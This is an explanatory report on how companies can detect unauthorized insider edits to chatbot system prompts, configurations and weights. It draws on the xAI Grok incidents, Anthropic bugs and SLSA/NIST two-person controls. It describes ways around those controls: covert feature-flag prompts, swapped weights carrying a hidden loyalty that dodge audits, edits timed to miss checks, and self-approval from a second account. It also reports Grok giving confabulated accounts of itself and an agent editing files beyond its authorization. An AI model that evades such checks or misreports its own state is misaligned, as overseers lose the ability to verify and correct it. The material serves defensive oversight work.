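# Detecting Unauthorized Insider Edits to System Prompts, Configurations and Deployed AI Models

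## What determines a deployed model's behavior and who can change it

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok is an online service built around a large language model. Training on large amounts of text produces the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. The company that runs the service also shapes the answers with a system prompt, which is text it places before the user's message. It also controls the serving configuration, which includes routing, sampling settings, filters, tools, retrieval sources and feature flags. Training a model takes weeks or months, but staff can change a prompt or a setting in minutes. In 2025 xAI, which makes Grok, twice blamed unauthorized staff edits for political behavior in its chatbot.

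In information security, unauthorized edits are a problem of integrity, which is a separate goal from confidentiality (keeping secrets) and availability (keeping the service running). Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, define AI integrity as ensuring that AI systems are "free from secret or unauthorized modifications" that could compromise their outputs or behavior. They argue that integrity gets the least attention of the three. Outages immediately cost a company revenue, and a RAND report on the theft of weights provides a framework for protecting confidentiality, but integrity has no equivalent. Their analysis focuses on poisoned training data, though an insider who wants to change a model's answers quickly has easier targets.

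### One message through the service

Suppose a user asks a chatbot which of two parties' tax plans would leave a family better off. The message first reaches a router, software that decides which model will answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the conversation's type and complexity, the tools it needed and any explicit request to think hard. OpenAI kept training that router on signals such as users switching models, so its choices could change without anyone editing a rule.

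Ordinary settings that determine which model answers matter as much. As of December 2026, OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* says the choice depends on the user's plan, the selected thinking level and usage so far. ChatGPT automatically switches subscribers on the $200 plan to GPT-5.6 Thinking when they use up their weekly GPT-6 Pro allowance. Platform engineers and product managers usually control these rules, but on-call operators can redirect traffic during an outage. In business workspaces, the customer's own administrators may also limit which models members can use.

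Next, a program assembles the prompt by joining the system prompt, tool descriptions, anything the service remembers about the user, the earlier conversation and the new question into one long text. The system prompt typically sits in a code repository or a database, where product engineers edit it. Staff who run experiments can also change the prompt by using a feature flag to select among several versions. A feature flag is a switch that turns a variant on for chosen users without a new software release.

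Prompt edits are fast, even compared with other changes to a deployed model. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night to limit the damage, then began restoring the previous model on Monday, a process that took around 24 hours.

The code that assembles the model's input can alter answers by itself. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a March 2026 change to Claude Code, the company's coding assistant. Engineers meant to clear the model's old reasoning once from sessions idle for more than an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, which made the assistant forgetful and repetitive even though its weights and system prompt had not changed.

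To compare the tax plans, the model may call a search tool and use the results in its answer, so a list of permitted sites affects what it says. In Anthropic's web search tool, developers can attach a list of allowed or blocked domains to each request, and the customer's administrators can set an organization-wide list in a web console. A request can narrow the organization's list but cannot expand it. If a chatbot searches a company's own documents instead, whoever maintains that collection decides what it can find.

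Servers load the model's weights from large files and compute a probability for each possible next token, a word or piece of a word. Sampling settings control how the software picks from those probabilities, and on many current models an effort setting controls how long the model reasons before answering. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium on March 4, 2026, and reversed the change on April 7 after users complained. Researchers produce the weights and a smaller group of infrastructure engineers puts them on the servers, so fewer people can usually replace the weights than can edit a prompt. The servers must also be configured correctly. InfoQ (2025) reported that a misconfiguration of servers running Claude corrupted its output, and that a separate routing error affected 16% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 in the worst hour.

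Finally, filters may check the question, the answer or both. They are often small models, called classifiers, that score a text for some kind of harm, and the text is blocked if its score passes a threshold. Safety staff usually manage the thresholds and the lists of forbidden topics. A stricter threshold on political subjects would turn the tax answer into a refusal, even though the model had not changed.

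### Unauthorized changes and their look-alikes

A change is unauthorized when whoever makes it lacks the approval that the organization's rules require. If a company lets any engineer edit the prompt without approval, one who does so to promote a politician may have committed misconduct, but a search for missing approvals will not detect the edit.

Users can see the same symptoms after an authorized mistake. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt capping the length of the model's messages. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no problem. Engineers later removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop. The company withdrew the instruction on April 20. OpenAI's flattering update had also gone through review. Its measurements looked good, and the company launched it even though a few expert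 testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off.

Outside attackers can reach the same files without legitimate access. In February 2026 an autonomous AI agent built by the security firm CodeWall broke into Lilli, the internal chatbot of the consultancy McKinsey, by sending database commands through an unprotected interface. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) reports that within two hours the agent could read and write the production database, including 95 system prompts. Without touching any code, a malicious intruder could have changed the advice consultants across the firm received. Checks on the prompts themselves would work against both employees and such intruders, but staff monitoring might not catch an intruder who has no staff account.

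Management may also approve changes without properly disclosing them. In September 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that some conversations were moving to a different model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that OpenAI was testing a system that switched models, message by message, when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics. OpenAI had announced such routing earlier that month for moments of acute distress, as The Decoder noted, but users could see a particular switch only by asking which model was active. This change was not fully secret. A fully secret one would be an integrity failure under Banerjee and Aarne's definition, which covers secret modifications as well as unauthorized ones, but a control that compares the live system with its approved version would not detect it.

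A model's answers alone are seldom enough to determine whether its behavior came from an unauthorized edit, an executive's instruction or an accident of training. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Any of the three causes could produce that behavior, and telling them apart requires records from inside the company.

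### The kinds of insider

An insider is a person or automated agent with legitimate access to the systems that build or serve the model. Engineers routinely edit prompts, routing rules and release scripts, so a harmful edit is mixed in with many similar harmless ones. On-call operators, who respond when something breaks, often also have emergency access, which allows them to bypass normal review during an outage and have their changes reviewed afterwards. Contractors may have the same permissions as employees, even though another firm vets and supervises them.

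A stolen account belongs on the list even though the thief is an outsider, because the thief logs in with valid credentials and the activity is recorded under an innocent employee's name. Senior executives may be able to change little themselves, but they can order others to make changes and often have authority to override the controls. Banerjee and Aarne single out senior executives for scrutiny, and add that junior researchers and engineers have hands-on access to weights and training pipelines with less organizational visibility.

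Automated agents now hold their own credentials to write code and run services. Banerjee and Aarne list misaligned agents, AI systems whose goals have diverged from their developers' intentions, as a separate class of attacker. For anyone building checks, an agent's access matters more than its motive. Even an agent with no hidden goal, told to make answers shorter, might edit a prompt file that nobody had authorized it to touch.

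Banerjee and Aarne judge insider attacks on AI integrity to be moderately likely, because the threat of prosecution deters people but legitimate access and knowledge of monitoring gaps help those who try. The deterrent may be weaker than it looks because, as far as Banerjee and Aarne know, no court has tested whether the main US computer-crime statute covers an authorized employee who subverts a model through legitimate access.

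### What a check can establish

Preventing a change, detecting it and identifying who made it are separate tasks. A release system that rejects any prompt with only one approver prevents some edits. A program that compares the live prompt with the approved copy every few minutes can't prevent an edit, but it can detect one quickly. Neither control necessarily shows who made the edit. To find out, investigators look for a record that ties the edit to an account, then for evidence of who was using the account. A complete log doesn't help detect an edit if nobody reads it, but investigators could use it to identify the editor months later if someone first noticed the edit.

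Detection can be slow even when nobody is hiding anything. Anthropic began investigating complaints about Claude Code in early March 2026 and at first could not easily distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback. The changes behind the complaints affected different groups of users on different dates, and unrelated internal experiments made the reasoning bug hard to reproduce. Staff took more than a week to find and confirm that bug. A blatant political edit would probably be noticed sooner than a modest loss of coding quality, but an edit designed to escape notice could take longer.

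Many of the stronger checks rely on hashes, which are short fingerprints of files. The common function SHA-256 turns a file of any size, from a one-line prompt to hundreds of gigabytes of weights, into 256 bits. Identical copies give the same hash, and changing even one comma gives a completely different one. Comparing hashes can therefore show that two files differ, but not how much they differ or whether the difference matters. A hash also offers little protection if the insider who edits the file can edit the stored hash too.

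A digital signature closes that gap by showing that a particular private key was used to approve a file. The signer's software computes the file's hash and signs it with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check the result. An insider who later alters the file cannot produce a matching signature without the private key. The signature does not show whether the approved text was sensible, or whether the key was used by its owner or a thief.

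Other checks are probabilistic and can produce false alarms, which are alerts about legitimate changes, or missed detections, which are bad changes that raise no alert. Human reviewers can miss a great deal. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that asked permission to run commands. Partway through each session, the company replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these, while auto mode, which checks commands automatically, caught 89%. The test was artificial and the testers had less to lose than engineers guarding their own service, so the human figure may not apply to a company's prompt reviews. Still, the result makes it hard to assume that a person who clicks "approve" has read what is on the screen.

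False alarms matter because unauthorized changes are rare. Suppose a company makes 1,000 legitimate changes a month and has one unauthorized change. A check that catches 90% of bad changes and wrongly flags 1% of good ones will produce, on average, about ten false alarms and 0.9 real detections a month. Only about one alert in twelve will be real, and staff used to dismissing false alarms may dismiss it too.

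### Four test edits

Controls are easier to compare against fixed examples. The four edits below are hypothetical, and in each case the insider lacks the required approval.

**Edit A adds one sentence to the live system prompt.** The sentence might tell the model to present one party's tax plan favorably. The edit affects every user of that prompt and requires no new software or training. Anthropic's instruction on message length shows that a short, innocent-looking addition can have a measurable effect and still pass weeks of tests.

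**Edit B uses a feature flag to give 1% of users a different prompt, leaving the main prompt unchanged.** Companies need to be able to give some users a different version for ordinary work. For example, OpenAI tries candidate models on a small number of users before a full release. If the service assigns accounts to the group at random and keeps them there, an outside tester with one account has a 1% chance of ever getting the altered prompt. The tester would need about 300 accounts for a 95% chance of having at least one in the group.

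**Edit C replaces the weights with a lightly fine-tuned copy.** Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further, usually on a small set of examples. The copy can have the same size and speed as the original and answer nearly everything normally. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built such models from three sizes of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an openly available model. They gave the models a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition to advance a particular actor's interests. Under narrow conditions, the models encouraged users to take extreme, harmful actions favoring one politician, and otherwise they behaved like normal assistants. The largest had 32 billion weights, so the experiment shows that such a copy is feasible, but not how easily someone could slip one into a leading commercial service. Banerjee and Aarne call the substitution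 a model swap attack and consider checksums, a form of hash, the most promising defense.

**Edit D changes which sources a search tool may return.** An insider might block the sites of institutes that criticize one party's tax plan. The prompt and the weights remain as reviewers approved them, and the model may summarize its search results accurately. With Anthropic's search tool, someone who controls only the individual request can remove sites from an organization's list of allowed sites, but adding a site to that list requires a change in the administrators' console, which a review of the application's code would not cover.

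## What the public incidents show about how edits are made and noticed

Most of what outsiders know about staff edits to a live chatbot comes from three incidents at xAI in 2025. People on Elon Musk's social network X can tag xAI's chatbot, Grok, in a post, and it replies publicly underneath. Answers on the Grok app and website are private. The reply bot has its own system prompt, so an edit can change the public answers without affecting the private ones. Almost everything known about events inside the company comes from xAI and its engineers, who had reasons to present those events favorably.

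### February 2025: an instruction to ignore certain sources

xAI released its Grok 3 model in mid-February 2025. Within about a week, users noticed that the chatbot's instructions told it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." VentureBeat credited the screenshots to a user who posts about AI and law as Wyatt Walls. The change was a one-line prompt edit, like Edit A, but its effect was close to that of Edit D, because it took some sources out of consideration. The search tool could go on returning those sources as before, so a check on the tool's settings would have found nothing wrong.

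xAI soon confirmed the edit. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, collected posts by Igor Babuschkin, the cofounder who led xAI's engineering. He wrote that an employee had pushed a change "they thought would help without asking anyone at the company for confirmation." The employee had previously worked at OpenAI and, in Babuschkin's words, hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet." Babuschkin added that Musk was not involved at any point. On this account the insider was someone trying to be useful, and no sabotage took place.

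It is less clear which control failed. If the employee asked nobody, either xAI had no rule requiring a second approval or the employee got around it. But Babuschkin reportedly also said that code review had failed to catch the line, which would mean the change was reviewed. Blocking unreviewed changes would stop an employee from skipping review, but it would not help if a reviewer missed the problem.

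xAI gave no start time. Grok 3 had been out for only about a week, so the line cannot have been in that model's prompt for longer. Babuschkin said the company reversed the edit immediately once people pointed it out, and he took the episode as evidence that "the system is working as it should" because xAI let users read its prompts. He had a point, since users found the edit by reading the prompt itself and did not have to infer it from a pattern of slanted answers. But on his telling nobody at xAI noticed first.

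Removing the line did not restore the old answers. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) described tests from April in which Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump as major sources of misinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The article named fine-tuning or some adjustment of output probabilities as the suspected cause. Different search results or a routine model update could also have changed the answers, and the tests could not distinguish between these causes. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked xAI to be open about its other controls as well.

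### May 2025: an edit at 3:15 in the morning

On Wednesday, May 14, 2025, the reply bot began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory about attacks on white farmers, when answering unrelated questions. One user had asked about a picture of a dog. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists others who had asked about a wrestling match and how often HBO had renamed its streaming service. The Decoder credits Aric Toler, an investigative reporter at the New York Times, with documenting the pattern first. CNBC and Gizmodo then confirmed it independently.

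xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. It then posted a statement, which VentureBeat reproduced in full. At about 3:15 AM Pacific time on May 14, xAI said, someone had made an unauthorized modification to the reply bot's prompt. The modification directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic" and violated the company's policies. Whoever made it had circumvented the existing code review process for prompt changes.

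404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) reports that the behavior lasted "a few hours." Platformer agrees, and adds that someone then deleted many of the replies. xAI gave a start time but did not say when it restored the prompt, so outsiders could not tell whether the edit was still live when Grok also cast doubt, on May 15, on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder thought this answer might be a side effect of the same edit, which reportedly told the model to be skeptical of mainstream narratives.

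xAI did not name the person, publish the inserted text or explain how the edit got past review. Nor did it say what had happened to the staff involved. VentureBeat saw no way to tell a political stunt from a disgruntled employee's protest or a failed experiment. The word "circumvented" is also compatible with several technical routes. An engineer might have written directly to the live configuration, used emergency access, or approved the change from a second account. A colleague might have approved it without reading it, though that would be a stretch of the word. The hour proves little, since engineers work late and in other time zones.

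The statement promised three remedies:

- xAI would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, where the public could review every change and comment on it.
- It would add checks and measures so that employees could not modify the prompt without review.
- It would set up a monitoring team, working around the clock, to respond to bad answers that automated systems had missed.

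Only the second remedy would stop an edit like the one in May before users saw it. xAI gave no details of it, so outsiders could not judge whether it closed the route the editor had used. Publishing the prompt helps only after an edit is made, and only if the published prompt is the one the service uses, which readers on GitHub cannot confirm. The monitoring team would catch edits with obvious effects. None of the three would reliably reveal a replacement of the weights (Edit C) or a change to the list of permitted sources (Edit D), unless the answers became strange enough for the monitoring team to notice.

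### July 2025: retired instructions return

Over the July 4 weekend, Musk announced that xAI had significantly improved Grok, and users soon complained of a rightward tilt. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, linked the complaints to a system prompt change that told the chatbot to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. xAI did not describe this change as unauthorized.

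A much worse incident followed on July 8, when the reply bot posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler." This time xAI did not blame a rogue employee. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the company gave its explanation late that Friday night. xAI said that at about 11 PM Pacific time on July 7, it had updated software upstream of the bot that helps prepare its input. The update unexpectedly added a block of retired instructions to what the model received.

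xAI's engineers looked for the cause by ablation, which means removing parts of the input and checking whether the behavior goes away. They blamed three of the added instructions. One told the bot to be blunt and unafraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the last told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Together, xAI said, these made the bot take its lead from earlier posts in a thread, so that under a hateful post it tended to produce more hate.

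The update was live for 16 hours before xAI switched the reply bot off, at around 3 PM on July 8. xAI said it noticed the bad responses that morning and began investigating immediately. If so, the bot kept posting for at least three hours after staff knew of the problem. xAI did not say whether the monitoring team it had promised in May reported the problem. It said it normally tests the bot's prompt and tools end to end before a release, but did not explain why those tests missed the added lines. Afterwards it deleted the retired code, restructured the system and promised to publish the new prompt.

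Some observers doubted that a prompt could do so much. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) wrote *No, Grok, No* before xAI explained the incident. He was confident that adding the one suspicious line users were sharing to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have caused similar behavior, and he thought fine-tuning, helped along by other changes, was the most likely cause. xAI later blamed several lines, which partly answers his objection. Mowshowitz also relayed reports that the private version of Grok had behaved normally. If both versions used the same weights, which outsiders could not confirm, this fits a fault in the reply bot's own software better than a change to the weights.

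If xAI's account is right, a control that only guards the prompt file would have missed the July failure, because the extra text came from another part of the program. Comparing the file with its approved copy would have shown no difference. To find the extra text, an engineer would have had to record and compare the complete text sent to the model. Users faced a similar puzzle over the holiday weekend, when one remarked that Grok's answers had changed but its published prompts had not. Mowshowitz wondered whether the sources Grok retrieved were responsible, but could not tell whether anyone had deliberately steered them.

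### The chatbot's own testimony

During each incident, people asked Grok what had happened to it, and news stories sometimes repeated its replies next to the company's statements. The replies deserve much less weight than the statements. In May, Grok told some users that it had instructions to treat "white genocide" as real, but when CNBC asked whether it was specifically programmed to promote the idea, it answered no. After xAI's statement, Grok replied that "some rogue employee" was responsible, and when a Rolling Stone writer asked whether the employee was Musk, it answered that Musk would have no need to sneak around. In July, it told one user that Musk had adjusted it, and a few days later it told others that the company had fixed a bug.

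These replies conflict because the model can't access the company's records. A system prompt is part of the model's input, so the model can sometimes copy it out accurately, as it did in February with a line that Babuschkin confirmed. The input doesn't include the editor's name, the motive or the route around review, so a model that answers questions about them is guessing or repeating posts it found on X. Mowshowitz warned in July that nobody can rely on what an AI model says about itself. Musk made a similar point in August 2025, when X briefly suspended Grok's account and the bot gave users a reason. He said that it didn't actually know why.

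Even when a model recites its system prompt, the text needs corroboration, because a model can invent a plausible instruction, particularly when the user's question suggests one. The Decoder published text from a post by the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci and carefully labeled it as Grok's temporary system prompt "according to Grok." An investigator could ask again in fresh conversations, with neutral wording and from different accounts, to see whether the model repeats the same text. A match would be a good lead, but proof would have to come from the stored prompt and the record of who changed it.

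### Faults, approved changes and hostile users

Chatbots also misbehave when no employee has broken a rule, and these cases show how long people take to notice a less obvious effect. In August 2025 some users began to report worse answers from Claude. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that the early reports looked like normal variation. The company began to investigate only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent, and found three separate infrastructure bugs. Early reports about Claude Code in 2026 also looked like normal variation.

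The oldest bug dated from August 5 and sent about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for a different purpose. Two more bugs arrived on August 25 and 26. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its machines sent more requests to the wrong servers, and the misrouted share peaked at 16% two days later. As InfoQ reported, each bug produced different symptoms on different hardware at different rates, so the complaints did not point to one cause. Anthropic deployed its initial fixes between September 2 and 4 and finished the rest by September 18.

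The fault ran for about three weeks before the company started looking for it, and it affected roughly as many requests as Edit B would affect users. The comparison is rough because a user who sees political propaganda may post a screenshot and so expose Edit B sooner.

An approved prompt edit can be hard to trace too. The Claude Code instruction of April 2026 limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response. InfoQ (2026) reports that ablations revealed the 3% drop in quality in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. xAI used the same method in July 2025 on a problem that was much easier to detect. When a bot praises Hitler, engineers can see within a few trials whether removing a line has helped, but they need many more trials to measure a 3% difference.

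In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with management-approved safeguards that weakened its answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure for training large models. Users could not see when this happened. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected the safeguards to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics learned of them from a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's safety testing. Within about a day of the release, Anthropic apologized and said it would make the safeguards visible. Without that paragraph, critics would have had to detect a deliberate weakening in about three of every 10,000 requests.

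Outsiders can also make an unaltered chatbot look as though an insider has tampered with it. In August 2026 Grok posted false and offensive accusations against Musk, along with calls for his assassination. *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports Grok's own explanation, that it was repeating inflammatory text from user profiles. Prompt injection means planting text in material that a model will read so that the model treats the text as an instruction. If this explanation is right, the prompt, the serving configuration and the weights could all have matched their approved versions throughout. But because it comes from Grok itself, it is weak evidence, for the reasons given above. Screenshots cannot settle the question either, because posts addressed to Grok can carry instructions that readers do not see, as Mowshowitz noted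 in 2025.

The best-known case of alleged sabotage inside an AI company concerns training, not a live service. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with the training of a model in a research project. Rumors had circulated of heavy losses across thousands of chips. ByteDance called those reports exaggerated and said its commercial models were unaffected. The case shows that junior staff can damage work on weights, but not how quickly anyone would notice altered weights in a product.

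### The known cases side by side

| Case | What changed | How long it ran | Who noticed | Explanation and its source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, 2024 | Training of a research model | Not established | Not established | Malicious intern, according to the company |
| Grok, February 2025 | One line in the system prompt | About a week at most in Grok 3 | Users reading the prompt | Employee acted without asking, according to Babuschkin |
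| Grok, May 2025 | The reply bot's system prompt | A few hours of visible effects | X users and a reporter | Unauthorized edit that circumvented review, according to xAI |
| Grok, July 2025 | Software that added retired instructions to the input | 16 hours | X users; xAI staff by the next morning | Faulty update, according to xAI |
| Claude, August–September 2025 | Routing, server settings and a compiler fault | Weeks | Users, through complaints | Infrastructure bugs, according to Anthropic |
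| Claude Code, April 2026 | System prompt limit on message length | Four days | Anthropic, while investigating complaints | Approved edit with an unforeseen cost, according to Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Hidden limits on help with AI research | About a day before the company reversed course | Readers of the system card | Approved policy, according to Anthropic |
| Grok, August 2026 | Possibly nothing on xAI's side | Not established | X users | Prompt injection, according to Grok |

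Only two of these eight cases are edits that, by the company's own account, staff made to a live chatbot without asking or by evading review. Both were easy to notice. The February line named two very famous men in a prompt that anyone could read, and the May edit made the bot bring up South Africa even in conversations about baseball. If the May instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, far fewer people would have seen the result, and those who did might have attributed it to the model's training.

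The reply bot's posts were public, which also made the problem easier to notice. Mowshowitz quotes the researcher Andrew Critch, who saw some good news in the July incident because it happened on a social network where anyone could search the posts. Most chatbots answer one person at a time in private, so a user who gets a slanted answer has nothing to compare it with, and a reporter can't search other users' conversations for a pattern.

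A list of known incidents therefore overstates how easy edits are to notice. Suppose staff across the industry made ten blatant edits and ten quiet ones, and outsiders noticed nine of the blatant ones and one of the quiet ones. The public record would show ten edits, nine of them blatant, and a reader might conclude that insiders are clumsy and that users catch them quickly. The real proportions are unknown. A company that has never announced an unauthorized edit may have had none, may have found some and not disclosed them, or may have missed them.

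## Requiring a second person to approve every change

After the May 2025 edit, xAI promised that employees would no longer be able to change Grok's prompt without review. Security engineers call such a rule two-person control or dual authorization. It applies the older principle of separation of duties, under which no single employee controls every step of a sensitive task. The rule works only if it covers every way to change the live service. xAI said that the May edit got around an existing review process and that July's retired instructions never passed through the prompt file.

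### Setting up the controls

The first step is to list every setting that shapes the model's answers. Engineers can record the complete input that reaches the model for a few real requests, then trace each part back to the place where staff can edit it. They also find where staff can edit routing rules, sampling settings, filter thresholds, feature flags, search tools and the files that hold the weights. Some of these settings are in places that few people think of as code, such as the web console where an administrator could make Edit D.

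Next, the team moves each item into version control, software such as Git that keeps every past version of a set of files and records which account changed what and when. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends this for "configuration as code," meaning settings that engineers keep as text files and manage like a program. Weights files are too large for most of these systems, so the team stores a text file containing their hash instead. Anyone who wants to deploy a new model then has to change that file.

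The third step is to stop engineers from typing new prompts straight into the production database, since version control achieves little if they can bypass it. Only a release program holds the credentials to write to the live service, and it accepts files only from a protected branch, a line of versions to which the repository applies extra rules. For weights, NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) suggests that developers consider preventing all human access.

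The repository can now enforce the central rule, refusing any change to the protected branch until someone other than the author approves it.

The release program then sends the approved version to a small share of users, waits, and widens the share if nothing looks wrong. Booth and colleagues recommend such staged releases, with waiting times and automatic rollback to the last good configuration. Staging limits the harm from a bad change that reviewers missed, but only if staff measure something that the change affects. Staff who track only error rates and server speed, for example, would miss a sentence in the system prompt that slants answers about taxes.

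Staged release also gives an insider new openings. Edit B abuses the system that sends a new prompt to 1% of users, so reviewers need to approve the share of users, how they are chosen and the end date along with the text. Rolling back to an earlier version is also risky because it puts old text back into use. Booth and colleagues recommend blocking unauthorized rollbacks to vulnerable versions of software. For a chatbot, that would mean an insider could not restore a retired prompt just because somebody approved it a year ago.

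Finally, a program reads the prompt, flags and other settings from the running service on a schedule and compares them with the approved versions in the protected branch. Banerjee and Aarne recommend the same periodic check for weights, using hashes. If the program runs every 15 minutes and the insider does not know the schedule, an edit that lasts five minutes has a one-in-three chance of being live during a check. An insider who knows the schedule can avoid the checks entirely, so irregular times are better. Separate teams should run the comparison and the releases, or one person could alter both the service and the check on it.

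### What SLSA and NIST ask for

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a security framework for organizations that make or use software. Its *Source* part, which covers source code, has four levels. The first requires version control, and the second adds a reliable history with evidence of how each version was created. The third requires the repository to enforce the organization's own rules. Only the fourth requires two trusted people to agree to every change on a protected branch, so a company could reach Level 3 and still let one engineer make Edit A alone.

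SLSA defines a trusted person as a human whom the organization has authorized to propose and approve changes. Two trusted people must agree to each change, either the author and a reviewer or, if someone else wrote it, two reviewers. Approval applies only to the final text, because otherwise an insider could get approval for a harmless sentence and then replace it. Approval also applies to a single context, so a prompt that reviewers accepted for an internal test bot needs a new review before the public service can use it. The repository must also clearly show reviewers what accepting the change would do. If software assembles a prompt from several files, a reviewer would arguably need to see the full assembled text as well as the changed line.

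The threat analysis in the SLSA specification describes an attack that would work well on prompts. An insider submits two versions together, one that adds a bad line and one that removes it, so the reviewer sees no net change. If the first version enters the protected history, a release program that accepts any version from that history could send it to users. SLSA's remedy is to review every version in the history in the same way.

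The SSDF draft, which NIST planned to finalize by March 31, 2026, is looser. A company could follow it without requiring a second person to approve changes. The draft gives approval by a code's owner as only one example of how to protect code, and the example covers changes made by other people, not by the owner. It also lets each organization decide whether to have people review code, tools analyze it, or both.

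The 2024 guidance for AI developers leaves a larger gap because it excludes deployment and operation, when staff make most prompt edits. It suggests multi-party authorization as one possible protection for model weights. It treats prompts as inputs that software should check and gives no advice on staff who rewrite the system prompt.

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a general catalog for all kinds of computer systems, includes a control that requires two people. According to the copy in myctrl.tools' *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization*, two qualified individuals must approve and implement each change, and both must have the skill to judge whether it is correct. But each organization specifies which components the control covers, so it applies to prompts and feature flags only if the organization lists them.

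SLSA has a similar gap because its rules apply only to what is in the repository. If staff switch flags in a separate console, those changes never reach the protected branch. A company could truthfully report Level 4 for its source code even if a single engineer can still give 1% of users a different prompt.

### Edit A with and without the controls

Without the controls, an engineer might open an internal web page, add the sentence about tax plans to the live prompt and click "save," which replaces the old text in the database. If the page keeps a history, it shows which account made the change and when. If the page connects to the database through one shared account, the database record shows only that the change came from the tool. Nobody else gets a notice. If the engineer deletes the sentence a week later, the company may have no record of the prompt the model was using when it answered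 users that week.

With the controls in place, the same sentence leaves a record at each step.

| Step | What happens to the sentence | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The engineer cannot save to production and has to propose the sentence in the repository | The exact wording, the engineer's account and the time |
| Review | A colleague questions, rejects or approves it | The colleague's account, any comments and the version approved |
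| Staged release | The release program sends the approved version to a few users, then to more | The version, the share of users and the time of each stage |
| Scheduled comparison | The live prompt matches the approved one | A dated result showing a match |
| Attempted bypass | The engineer finds a database password and writes the sentence directly | A database log entry, if logging is on, and a mismatch at the next comparison |

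The engineer now has to show the sentence to a colleague or risk a mismatch. The colleague may approve it, in which case the comparison reports a match and any control that searches for missing approvals does not flag it. But investigators who later learn of biased answers can find the sentence, its author and its reviewer within minutes. That prospect may deter some people from trying.

### Ways around the rule

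A forgotten second copy of the prompt can bypass these controls. A team may move the main prompt into the repository but leave behind a database field that overrides it, perhaps one that stores special wording for one customer. As with Grok's retired instructions, only a comparison of the complete text sent to the model would reveal the override.

Exceptions to the rule create similar gaps. SLSA gives the example of a company that requires two people to approve every change except those to documentation, which it defines as any file whose name ends in ".md". An insider can then hide a malicious program in a file called help.md. This exception is especially dangerous for AI companies because engineers often write prompts in .md files, so it could let one person change the system prompt without anyone else's approval.

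Most services need an exception for emergency access. When OpenAI's staff edited ChatGPT's prompt on a Sunday night to curb its flattery, waiting until a colleague was awake to approve the change would have prolonged the problem. NIST's catalog, as reproduced in G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53*, tells organizations to consider the risk of requiring two people when staff must respond immediately.

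If nobody reviews emergency changes afterwards, an insider could declare a minor emergency and leave a biased sentence in the system prompt for good. A safer design alerts a second person as soon as someone uses emergency access, ends that access after a few hours, and automatically undoes the change unless a colleague approves it within a day. If a company makes 1,000 changes a month and 2% of them are emergencies, one person could review all 20.

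Administrators can remove the review rule. SLSA describes one who switches off the review requirement, adds a change and switches the requirement back on to hide what happened. To prevent this, a company can treat the rule as another setting in the inventory and require two administrators to change it. According to the catalog's entry on separation of duties, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, people who administer access should not also administer the audit functions. An administrator could then switch off the rule but not erase the record of doing so. Under SLSA, adding a version while the rule is off also breaks the organization's claim of continuous enforcement, which has to start again from a later version.

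One person may also control two accounts. In another of SLSA's examples, an insider proposes a change from one account and approves it from the other, which often belongs to a bot the insider can influence. The record then shows two names, although only one person acted.

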